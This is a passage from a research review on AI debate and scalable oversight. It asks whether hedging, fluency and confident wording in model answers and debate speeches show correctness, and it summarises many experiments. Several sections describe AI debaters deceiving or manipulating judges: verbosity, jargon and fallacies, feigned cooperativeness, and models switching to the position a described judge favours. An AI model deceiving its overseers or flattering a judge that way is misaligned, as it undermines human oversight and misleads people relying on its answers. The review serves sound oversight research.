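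Their results also show that the effects of different style cues are hard to separate. Bold text was associated with 20% higher odds of winning in a regression that included formatting, but 11% higher odds when they added length and language. An experimenter testing whether style helps a debate judge should therefore report the value of all the style features together, and be cautious about attributing it to individual features.

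### Rewriting both speeches in one style

The other test of added value compares two groups of judges and doesn't need a content score. One group reads the original speeches. The other reads them after an editor, usually a language model, has rewritten both in the same flat style. In the lease case, the rewritten speeches might be "Clause 9 forbids subletting, and nothing later changes it" and "Clause 9 forbids subletting, but an amendment lifts the ban for the upper floor."

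If accuracy falls, the judges were probably getting useful information from the style, and if it rises, the style was misleading them. If accuracy stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the judges may have ignored the style, or it may have helped them about as often as it hurt.

The result depends on the judge as much as on the debaters. In the worked example, with the same debaters, flattening the speeches would lower the result by 3 points for a judge who breaks ties by tone and would not change it for one who tosses a coin. Results from human judges also can't replace results from AI judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred the formatted version of an answer 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human figure comes from only two people and 30 pairs.

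The main danger is that the rewriting changes what the speeches claim. Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings, and between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. When told to preserve certainty, the models raised and lowered it about equally often, but they still changed it in around 40% of rewrites.

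Hedges are especially hard to handle when rewriting an argument in a flat style, because removing "probably" changes the claim, while keeping it leaves some of the difference in tone. An experimenter could run the test with and without the hedges and see whether the result changes.

Priest's experiment illustrates other safeguards. A model rewrote consumer complaints in a plain, polite style before an AI system decided on a remedy. Two other AI models compared a sample of the rewritten complaints with the originals. One flagged changes of fact that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of them, and the other in 11.7%. Priest also deliberately altered the facts of some complaints to check that the decisions still responded to facts after the rewriting, and they did. For GPT-4o-mini, the plain style removed 94% of the gap in remedies between complaints written in college-educated and less educated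 styles. But in another system the rewriting reversed two such gaps, and it didn't make decisions on individual complaints more consistent. The complaints had no known correct remedies, so the experiment couldn't test whether the decisions became more accurate.

Two experiments rewrote material with known answers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions to maths problems that an AI judge had badly misgraded and put them into a standard format. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them, so untidy presentation was not the main cause of its errors. But the sample included only misgraded solutions, so the experiment could not have shown whether standardising the format would make the judge misgrade solutions it had graded correctly because of their style.

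*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) asked AI judges to find the step at which an AI agent had gone wrong, and reworded the agent's reasoning at that step in 285 records. With the rewording, GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%. The confidence intervals range from a drop of roughly 2 or 3 points to a gain of 4 or 5, so the test could easily have missed an effect as large as the 3 points in the worked example. The rewording also wasn't meant to put everything in a common style.

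A judge that gives every text the same score is perfectly insensitive to style but useless, as Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They wrote 15 versions of each of 600 scientific ideas. Some changed only the presentation, for example by adding overconfident wording, while others added substance, removed it or introduced flawed reasoning. Besides sensitivity to style, they measured how often a judge scored the better version higher, which AI judges did only 50% of the time. This rose to 76% when they added a separate module that identified a text's stylistic features for the judge, although sensitivity to style fell only modestly. Every idea appeared in every style, so the experiment can't show whether good ideas usually come in confident prose.

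In a consultancy, the experimenter should also report results for correct and incorrect answers separately. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges and found that a plain explanation made them reject incorrect answers 12.7 points less often, and a deliberately persuasive one 12.5 points less often. The judges could have become worse at telling right from wrong, or more willing to accept any answer. To tell which, the experimenter also needs to know how the explanations changed the rate at which judges accepted correct answers.

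None of these experiments took a debate with a known answer and rewrote both sides in a neutral style. That test would most directly measure how useful style is to a debate judge as evidence of correctness.

### Reliance without validity: the detective debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used debates with known answers to test whether manipulative ways of arguing sway human judges. They had AI models argue over who was guilty in four short detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the full story, but the judges saw only the debate, which consisted of two factual openings, two arguments and two rebuttals.

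For each story, Liu and colleagues produced one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68. In each manipulated debate, one side used one of four techniques in its argument and rebuttal. These were anchoring (tying the case to facts presented early on), verbosity, jargon and a logical fallacy. Each technique appeared equally often on the correct and wrong sides, and the opponent's speeches stayed the same as in the ordinary debate. After exclusions, there were 369 participants, who each judged one debate and received a small bonus if they picked the real culprit.

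The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a technique and 49.7% of the time when the opponent did. The shift is half of that difference. In ordinary debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, more often than when either side used a technique. This suggests that the techniques helped only second speakers, but only 72 people judged ordinary debates, too few to be confident.

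The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, and there was no evidence that they differed from one another. Each estimate is based on about 75 judges, so the study can't show which techniques work.

Some of the techniques changed more than style. The verbose side got an extra supporting reason, anchoring changed the plan of the argument, and a fallacy is an error in reasoning. Jargon is the closest to a pure style cue, and its estimated effect is 7.2 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 17.8. The study did not vary expressed confidence separately.

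Six AI models judged every manipulated debate before any person saw it. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations selected for working on AI judges, and unselected ones might well have less effect on people.

The experiment measures how much judges rely on these techniques, but it can't show whether the techniques are evidence of correctness. Liu and colleagues gave them to correct and incorrect sides equally often, so a judge who noticed jargon learned nothing about who was guilty. The 30% of judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others (48% of the time compared with 63%), yet they were no better at finding the culprit, because the side they avoided was right half the time. If only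 dishonest debaters used these techniques, the judges' overall shift toward the manipulated side would lower accuracy by about 9 points. If only honest debaters used them, it would raise accuracy by about as much.

In the study, some of the apparent advantage of speaking first may come from differences in question difficulty. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so these figures compare two stories with two others, and the first two may have been easier.

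An experimenter would measure validity with the same stories by leaving the debaters' style unchanged and counting how often the debater accusing the real culprit wrote the longer, more confident or more technical speech. Four stories would be far too few, because a pattern peculiar to one story would affect a quarter of the data.

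## What confident wording says about ordinary model answers

A model giving its own answer has no assigned position to defend, so its wording may reflect how reliable the answer is. This is also the easiest case to measure, because researchers need only ordinary responses to questions with known answers.

### Signals a judge can and can't see

A model can show uncertainty by hedging unprompted ("I think it was 1912") or by stating a percentage when asked how sure it is. As it writes, it also computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities show how strongly it favoured the words it chose over the alternatives.

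A judge can always see any hedges in an answer, but sees a percentage for the model's confidence only if someone asked for one. Judges usually can't see token probabilities, because many commercial services hide them. A judge who can query the model can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compares these signals on three sets of short factual questions. The table gives each signal's AUROC for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

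| Signal | Can a judge see it? | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted hedging | Yes | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Hedging after an instruction to hedge when unsure | Yes | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Stated percentage | If someone asks for it | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Token probabilities | Rarely | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | If the judge can ask again | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

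Unprompted hedging, which judges see without having to ask for it, was the least informative signal on SimpleQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. The order differs between models, though. On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4's confidence percentages were no better than guessing (0.49), while its unprompted hedges scored 0.62. Tao and colleagues also counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so some of hedging's score comes from refusals, which don't help a judge choose between two answers.

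### What a hedge is worth

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied the wording of models' answers, excluding refusals. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, two Gemma models, one Qwen model and one Nemotron model). Each question came in two forms, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

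Two raters, who couldn't see which model had written an answer, sorted the answers into three levels by how confident the wording was. Answers with phrases such as "I think" or "might" counted as hedged, and those with words such as "definitely" counted as assertive. Everything else, including plain statements, went in the middle.

When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Across both forms, they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were emphatic, and most were plain statements.

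A judge can use these figures to work out how much a hedge should change the estimated chance that an answer is wrong. About 44% of answers were wrong, so before looking at the wording, the odds of an error are 44 to 56, or 0.79 to 1. Hedges appeared 2.2 times as often in wrong answers as in right ones (24.7 divided by 11.1). Multiplying the odds by 2.2 gives about 1.75 to 1, or a 64% chance that a hedged answer is wrong. Unhedged wording appeared 0.85 times as often in wrong answers as in right ones (75.3 divided by 88.9), so the absence of a hedge lowers the chance of an error only from 44% to 40%.

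| Wording | Share of wrong answers | Share of right answers | Likelihood ratio for error | Chance the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 24.7% | 11.1% | 2.2 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 75.3% | 88.9% | 0.85 | 40% |

A hedge lowers the estimated chance that an answer is correct by 20 points, while the absence of one raises it by only 4. A judge of these models should therefore mark down a hedged answer noticeably, but give an unhedged one almost no credit for sounding sure. The effects differ in size because only about 17% of answers had a hedge, so most right answers and most wrong ones had none.

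The same rarity explains why the AUROC was only 0.56, even though hedging is a moderately good cue when it appears in just one of two answers. If someone picks one right and one wrong answer at random, about 70% of the time both are hedged or neither is, and AUROC counts each of those pairs as half correct. In the other 30%, the hedged answer is the wrong one about 72% of the time.

Some of this could arise because some questions are harder than others, which wouldn't help a judge comparing two answers to the same question. But when Sadi and colleagues fitted a regression that accounted for differences between questions and between models, the odds of a hedge were still 2.45 times as high for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9). Suppose two such models give different answers, one of them is right, and only one model hedges. If they hedge independently, a ratio of 2.45 means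 the hedging model has a 71% chance of being wrong, and the confidence interval gives a range of about 60% to 80%. The lease case, where the hedging side is right, would be the less common outcome if both sides were ordinary assistants.

Hedging was a poor sign that a model was guessing. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or named the person or thing the model had assumed.

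These results may not hold for models that think at length before answering, because Sadi and colleagues switched reasoning off in the two Gemma models and used the lowest setting for the other three. They also told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. The middle level of wording included "likely", so some answers counted as unhedged did contain a weak hedge. The raters agreed only moderately about the wording until they reread the definitions and scored it again.

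In other tests, hedging ranged from no signal of error to a much stronger one. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), four models wrote 5,460 free-text answers about MRI physics and scanner operation, and hedging didn't predict errors, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for every model. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) had four models label what teachers were doing in classroom transcripts and briefly justify each label. The justifications for wrong labels were five times as likely to rely on words such as "might" and "could" as those for correct ones. A model may hedge more when explaining a judgement than when recalling a fact, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. A likelihood ratio from one kind of question should be checked before it is applied to another.

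### Hedges in the reasoning

Letting a model reason first seems to make its hedges more informative. Tao and colleagues ran GPT-5 on SimpleQA with almost no reasoning and then with its default amount, roughly 1,000 extra tokens per question. Its hedges matched its accuracy substantially better with the default amount. The figures from Sadi and colleagues may therefore understate what a judge could learn from a model that reasons at length.

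The reasoning text contains more information about whether an answer is correct. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) studied seven reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. It counted hedges, such as "maybe", in each model's reasoning before its answer, and divided that count by one plus the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check". Reasoning that raises a doubt and then checks it therefore scores lower than reasoning that leaves the doubt open. This ratio had an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as asking the models for a percentage.

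About a quarter of the reasoning texts had no hedges, and 96% of the answers that followed them were right, compared with about 80% overall. The absence of hedges in reasoning thus multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 6, compared with only about 1.2 for the final answers that Sadi and colleagues studied. Models hedge often while they reason, so a text with no hedges is unusual and probably means the question was easy for that model.

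A debate judge may not be able to use this signal. The judge normally reads the speech and not the reasoning behind it, and some commercial services show only a summary of the reasoning. Part of the signal comes from how easy the question is, which is the same for both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced hedge-free summaries for 53% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash for only 1%, so a lack of hedging means different things from different models.

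Visible hesitation doesn't always mean that a model is undecided. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each reasoning text where the model's answer was settled and compared the wording before and after it. In three models, "wait" and "but" were among the most common signs of deliberation both before and after that point.

### Whether wording follows internal confidence

If a model's internal state predicts whether its answer is right, wording that reflected that state would help a judge. There is good evidence that the internal state does predict this. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured how uncertainty changes as a model works through a problem and found that the pattern of change strongly predicts correct answers in mathematics and logic.

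The link between a model's internal confidence and its wording is less dependable. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had another model score how decisive each step of a reasoning text sounded, then compared the scores with estimates of the first model's internal confidence. For whole texts, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with an estimate based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with one based on repeated sampling, which checks whether the model would take the same step again.

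Whether the wording counts as faithful depends on how one measures confidence. The higher figure is less impressive because token probabilities partly reflect how predictable the phrasing is. A model can write a firm sentence fluently and still contradict it on the next attempt.

Decisiveness also tracked accuracy poorly across subjects. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 76% of legal reasoning problems correctly, but only 6% of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Its reasoning was nearly the same in decisiveness on both, scoring 0.67 on the legal problems and 0.68 on the exam on a scale from 0 to 1.

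Gani and colleagues also compared models before and after training on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while both internal estimates they used rose slightly. The training had taught the model to question and correct itself more often in its writing without making it less confident. Developers can therefore change how sure a model sounds without intending to, and a judge's experience with one version may not apply to the next.

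A model might use hedges in an unusual but consistent way, such as always using "perhaps" to mean 80% confidence, and a judge could learn what they mean. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency across 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They told the models to hedge when uncertain, and estimated internal confidence by checking how often repeated answers contradicted the original. They then averaged that confidence over all the sentences containing each hedge.

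Within one dataset, a model's average confidence when it used a given hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge to within 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When averages from one dataset were applied to another, the typical error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. Most of a model's hedges also had similar averages, so they differed little in meaning.

The order was more stable, since a hedge that ranked low in one dataset tended to rank low in others. But much of that stability came from including sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its ranking. For most models, a judge can reasonably consider whether an answer contains a hedge, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" is weak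 evidence.

### Confidence when agents discuss a question

Discussion could make confidence more informative, because an agent that hears a good objection should become less sure. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested three GPT-5.5 agents that worked together to judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. One looked for unsupported claims, another for fair readings that would support them, and the third checked details and coverage. None of them had a verdict to defend. Each gave a verdict, a reason and a numerical confidence, then read the others' arguments and answered again.

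After the second round, an agent's confidence correlated only weakly with whether it was right (+0.10) and much more strongly with its own confidence in the first round (+0.69). Agents that were confident at the start mostly stayed confident, whether or not they were right. The AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.61, so the discussion added a little information. But agents that gave a confidence of 0.9 or more were right only about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those that gave 0.6 to 0.7.

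One likely reason is that the agents had little new to tell each other. They used the same model and evidence, and their second-round arguments were typically close in meaning to earlier ones. In this experiment, staying confident after hearing objections was mostly a habit of the agent, though it might impress a judge. Hedging in the written reasons was no better as a guide, since its correlation with correctness was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

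Token probabilities can also be better at identifying one participant's flawed arguments than another's. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one GPT-4o-mini agent, the Constructor, argued for a particular essay score, and another, the Auditor, criticised that argument. A GPT-5-mini judge graded each agent's arguments and flagged serious failures, such as invented evidence. Token probabilities identified the flagged arguments with an AUROC of 0.80 for the Constructor and 0.63 for the Auditor.

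Through the middle of an argument, the Constructor's token probabilities also averaged about 0.05 higher than the Auditor's. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a critic has more possible things to say at each point, which would make any one of them less probable. Someone comparing raw confidence scores would tend to favour whoever was building a case, regardless of who was right.

This result concerns the quality of the reasoning as judged by another model. The experiment didn't test whether the probabilities predicted the essay's correct score. Keramati and colleagues also tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the best for each role, so both figures would probably be lower on new essays.

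### Fluency on its own

There is little direct evidence on fluency. Researchers have studied hedging, but no good study has asked people to rate how clear and readable ordinary model answers are and then compared those ratings with correctness. Existing work relies on word counts and automatic scores, which capture only part of fluency.

The closest study is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on legal questions in Spanish. Models that wrote denser, harder-to-read prose at first seemed to give more correct answers. But readability formulas depend heavily on sentence length, and no reliable link remained after adjusting for length. With only 15 models to compare, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also compared models with each other, so it couldn't show whether a model's clearer answers are more often right than its other answers.

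Longer answers there tended to be more correct, with a correlation of 0.21 across 11,055 individual answers. But in the classroom study by Ahtisham and colleagues, shorter justifications were more often right for most kinds of label. This may be because a long legal answer covers more of what the question requires, while a long justification for a simple label reflects difficulty in choosing it. Length can also vary for reasons unrelated to correctness. In a separate test by Sadi and colleagues, models wrote an average of 188 words for an anonymous user and about 260 for one who claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher.

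Ahtisham and colleagues found that complexity didn't distinguish right from wrong justifications, but they measured it by counting words such as "but" and "however", which isn't a direct measure of how easily a text reads. Words that link a reason to a conclusion, such as "because", were more common in the right justifications. In Ji's study, an automatic coherence score had a correlation of +0.19 with correctness. This kind of coherence overlaps with sound reasoning, so a judge who follows the argument may already have taken it into account. These findings don't give a judge grounds to trust an answer because it reads well.

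### Making the wording more informative

Prompting can strengthen the weak signal in models' unprompted hedging, though the effect varies by model. When Tao and colleagues told models to hedge if they were unsure, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4's wording on SimpleQA rose from 0.62 to 0.82, while GPT-5's rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Gani and colleagues found that similar prompts improved reasoning models' accuracy but barely changed how well their wording matched their internal confidence.

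Training has produced steadier gains in matching a model's wording to its internal confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each question from a model and measured how often the answers agreed. They added a hedge to each answer based on that agreement, such as "possible" for about 50% and "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and then trained the model on the hedged answers. They scored the match between wording and confidence on a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. One 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty and 0.78 after training. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

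This makes a model's wording match how consistent its answers are, which is different from whether they are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten would learn to call it certain. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in a similar way and did check its wording against correctness. The AUROC of its unprompted wording rose from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, and from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, which it hadn't been trained on.

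Another approach edits a model's answers without changing the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated how confident each answer sounded, corrected that estimate using questions with known answers, and had a language model rewrite the answer with hedges to match. This reduced the gap between how sure answers sounded and how often they were right by up to 58%. The correction normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so by itself it doesn't help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones. But the method can also start from token probabilities or from agreement between repeated answers, giving a judge information in words that they otherwise couldn't see.

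Readers can interpret even a well-chosen hedge differently. Tao and colleagues point out that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%. Yeh and colleagues therefore represent each hedge as a range of likely interpretations instead of a single number. A judge who needs more precision has to ask the model for a percentage, then check how closely that model's percentages match how often its answers are correct.

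## Whether debaters assigned the correct answer sound better

A model giving its own answer tends to hedge more when it is wrong. A debater assigned a side is instructed to persuade, so it may not hedge more when its side is wrong. Debate experiments with known answers could settle this, but most recorded only which side won, which depends on evidence as well as style.

### The correct side had more to quote

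Khan and colleagues gave both debaters a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and hid it from the judge. They took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions on long texts, and kept hard ones that every reader with enough time had answered correctly. Each debate set the right answer against the most tempting wrong one. In each of three rounds, each debater wrote at most 150 words without seeing the opponent's speech for that round. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked exact matches as verified, and judges were told to trust only those.

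Without a debate, AI judges picked the right answer 48% of the time, so the questions alone did not help them identify it. With a debate, they picked it 76% of the time.

To measure how much defending the correct answer helps a debater win, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four language models with various methods of picking or revising drafts. They turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of their debates. Each debater got one rating for defending the correct answer and another for defending the wrong one, and the same model rated higher when it defended the correct answer.

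These ratings come from verdicts, so they reflect everything that influenced the judge. The correct side usually had better passages to quote, which could explain its whole advantage even if its prose was worse.

Quotations seem to have been what mainly persuaded the judges. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When Khan and colleagues reread the debates that human judges had got wrong, they found that the correct debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of them. Neither figure rules out an effect of style, because people don't always know what persuaded them, and the list of possible errors used in the rereading didn't include rhetoric or tone.

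Some of the advantage came from models that defended the wrong answer half-heartedly. They often conceded, so Khan and colleagues reworked their prompts and chose more plausible wrong answers to make this rarer. A debater that concedes will lose however well it writes. It may also sound hesitant, which would make tone a valid cue, but the hesitation would come from training that made these models reluctant to argue for falsehoods. A judge couldn't rely on that cue if a model's developers had trained the reluctance away.

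In the most useful experiment for judging the effect of prose, GPT-4-Turbo judged three versions of the debates: quotations only, prose only, and both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with prose alone. Khan and colleagues conclude that prose of any kind helps the incorrect debater. They kept prose in the debates for human judges because it is more natural to read.

In the lease case, a judge who saw only clause 9 and the amendment would probably answer correctly. Once the debaters can write prose, the dishonest one can falsely claim that the amendment applies to a different floor. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate tone, because prose also lets debaters add false claims. It is still evidence against the idea that honest debaters sound better in a way that helps the judge. If they did, adding prose to the quotations should have raised accuracy, unless false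 claims did even more harm. The result also comes from a single judge model, and Khan and colleagues had already capped argument length because that model preferred long arguments.

If false cases become harder to defend as a debate goes on, the correct side should do better in later rounds. The evidence from the same debates is mixed. A model that scored drafts for persuasiveness rated the correct debater's drafts higher as the rounds went on and the incorrect debater's lower. But AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and further rounds made the weaker judges less accurate.

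### Clumsy lies and skilled ones

In a study by Michael and colleagues, human judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4, as the consultant, argued for the wrong answer, and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. This looks like evidence that dishonest speakers give themselves away. The gap could be chance, since there were only 76 of these consultancies, but judges had little trouble with a dishonest GPT-4.

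Judges seem to have noticed mostly content. Michael and colleagues suggest that they caught GPT-4 in badly executed lies, or got it to make a good case for the other answer. In feedback sessions, participants recommended asking it to summarise the whole story or discuss the opposite answer, because its responses often revealed that it was defending the wrong answer. They also learned to distrust speeches with few quotations or barely relevant ones. Tone had less room to vary than usual, since the model's instructions were to write casually and not waste words trying to sound smart.

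Judges may have done worse with the honest GPT-4 because failing to catch a lie doesn't prove there isn't one. An honest consultant who quotes poorly can look much like a dishonest one who hides the best passage.

Human consultants were far better at deception than GPT-4. Most participants were student debaters, and dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore probably exposed by its lack of skill at defending a false answer in 2023. A judge who had practised on GPT-4 and learned to trust any consultant who argued competently would have done badly against the students.

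The feedback sessions also show speakers faking a cooperative manner. Judges warned one another not to believe a debater just for engaging with them, and dishonest consultants were advised to act compliant when a judge became suspicious. Honest and dishonest consultants can both seem cooperative because doing so requires no knowledge of the story.

Michael and colleagues attributed wrong verdicts to style less often than to problems with evidence. Among the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater failed to present important evidence in 46%, and the judge missed a clear argument in 38%. The two errors that involved style, trusting superficial behaviours and being swayed by rhetoric, were much rarer. Among the consultancies with human experts that ended in a wrong verdict, each of these errors occurred in 8%, or about two cases.

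Dishonest debaters took longer to write, and the designers hid the writing times from judges. The rough equivalent in AI debate is how much a debater reasons before it writes, which a designer can show to the judge or hide.

One transcript from the study shows that the debater with the correct answer can be the less polished writer. The question was why a Russian spy had sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct debater opened by calling the story "confusing af" and later asked the judge, "are u serious?" The opponent wrote a somewhat tidier account and claimed "Clear proof" of an alliance between Cuba and the Soviet Union. After the opening speeches, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer because of a misreading they later admitted. By the end, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. The correct debater's quotations came from later in the story, and the opponent hadn't disputed them.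 Michael and colleagues chose this transcript because it was interesting, so it can't show how common such debates are.

Michael and colleagues also asked participants to rate how clear each debater had been, a quality close to fluency, on a scale from 1 to 5 after each debate. But judges filled in the form after learning the correct answer, and someone who has just found out that a debater was wrong may remember the speech as muddled, so averages by side would need careful reading. In their results, Michael and colleagues compare AI and human debaters on ratings for evidence and for how well debaters answered each other.

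### Arguing against one's own belief

Carro and colleagues' experiment on belief-aligned arguments came closer to measuring how the two sides sounded. Most of its 145 questions were moral dilemmas with no official right answer, such as whether a judge should take a large bribe to let off someone who committed a minor crime. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each wrote three turns of about 200 words per debate, and Claude 3.5 Haiku decided which position was right.

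All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed, and belief-aligned arguments also won more often in consultancy. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against. Although arguments against the model's belief won less often, GPT-5-chat tended to rate them as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Clarity meant staying on the issue and using correct, unambiguous language, which is close to fluency.

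Carro and colleagues suggest an explanation from human psychology. Lying takes mental effort and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories, which a reader may mistake for quality. They caution that this may not carry over to AI systems. The set-up also left little room for longer stories, because both sides had the same limit of about 200 words per turn. The explanation might account for why the arguments read well, but it doesn't account for why they lost.

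A simpler explanation for the losses is that the judge already agreed with the debaters' beliefs. When different models debated the same question, or the same models swapped sides, the judge still chose the same position 78% to 86% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a lot. The four debaters seem to have shared many beliefs, as one would expect on a question like the bribe. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared them too, the argument that matched those beliefs would usually win because of its position, however well the model had written it.

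The design makes these two explanations hard to separate. Every model argues both positions, which allows a fair comparison between models. But if the models mostly agree, the argument that matches a model's belief is nearly always the one for the position most models believe. Questions on which two models disagree would help, because the same position would match one model's belief and contradict the other's. If the model that believed the position argued for it more persuasively, after adjusting for the two models' general skill, belief would be the more likely cause.

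The prompts may also help explain the clarity ratings. Carro and colleagues told each debater to convince a judge whose character they had designed to conflict with the debater's belief. In one case, where the model put doing one's duty above retribution, they described the judge as a vindictive person with a taste for vigilante justice. The real judge had no such character. A model arguing against its belief was therefore writing for a sympathetic reader, which may make it easier to write a clear argument than defending its belief to a hostile one.

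The ratings also came from a model, which may favor the same styles and positions as the models it rated. No person judged the debates or arguments. The experiment didn't measure how sure the arguments sounded, so it is evidence about fluency but not about expressed confidence.

### When the debater picks its side

Letting debaters choose their answers might restore a link between tone and correctness, because they would defend what they think is true. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports results for debates and consultancies with this choice, called "open". The experiment covered nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics and problems with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and equally strong or weaker models judged.

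However, the experimenters reused debates in which each debater had been assigned an answer to defend. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then treated the debater defending Gemini's answer as if it had chosen that side. No debater wrote its speeches after choosing a side, so the experiment can't show whether choosing changes how a debater writes.

In open consultancy, where the model argues for its own answer, judges were about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. If the model's defences of wrong answers did sound different, the difference didn't help these judges reject them. Adding an opponent, as open debate does, made judges less likely to follow the model's answer. They were much better at rejecting it when it was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right.

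Judges also did worse against a consultant whose wrong answer was the model's own than against consultants assigned wrong answers in general. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* attributes this to difficulty, since the questions the model gets wrong are harder than average and the judge is more likely to get them wrong too. The result also fits the objection that a model convinced of a false answer may defend it as well as a true one. The two explanations predict much the same thing because the wrong answers a model believes are mostly answers to hard questions.

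Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answer was right 88% of the time when it had an article to consult, 84% on text questions without one and 71% on questions with images, so the honest debater usually argues for what the model believes. Suppose the pattern from the moral dilemmas carried over, and readers found the argument against the model's belief clearer in 60% of pairs. On questions the model gets right 84% of the time, the honest debater would sound clearer in 84% × 40% plus 16% × 60% of debates, or about 43%. A judge who favoured the clearer speech would then do slightly worse than chance. The 60% is invented, and the pattern may well not carry over, but the example shows how a model could know the right answer and still write more clearly for the wrong one.

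Letting debaters choose their position creates another problem. Carro and colleagues asked models which position they would like to defend. When the description of the judge conflicted with a model's belief, the model often switched to the position the judge seemed likely to favour. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more in debate. All four rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. A debater told to win may therefore choose the answer the judge is most likely to accept. A developer who hopes that choice will make tone more informative should at least keep the judge's opinions from the debater.

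### Counting hedges on each side

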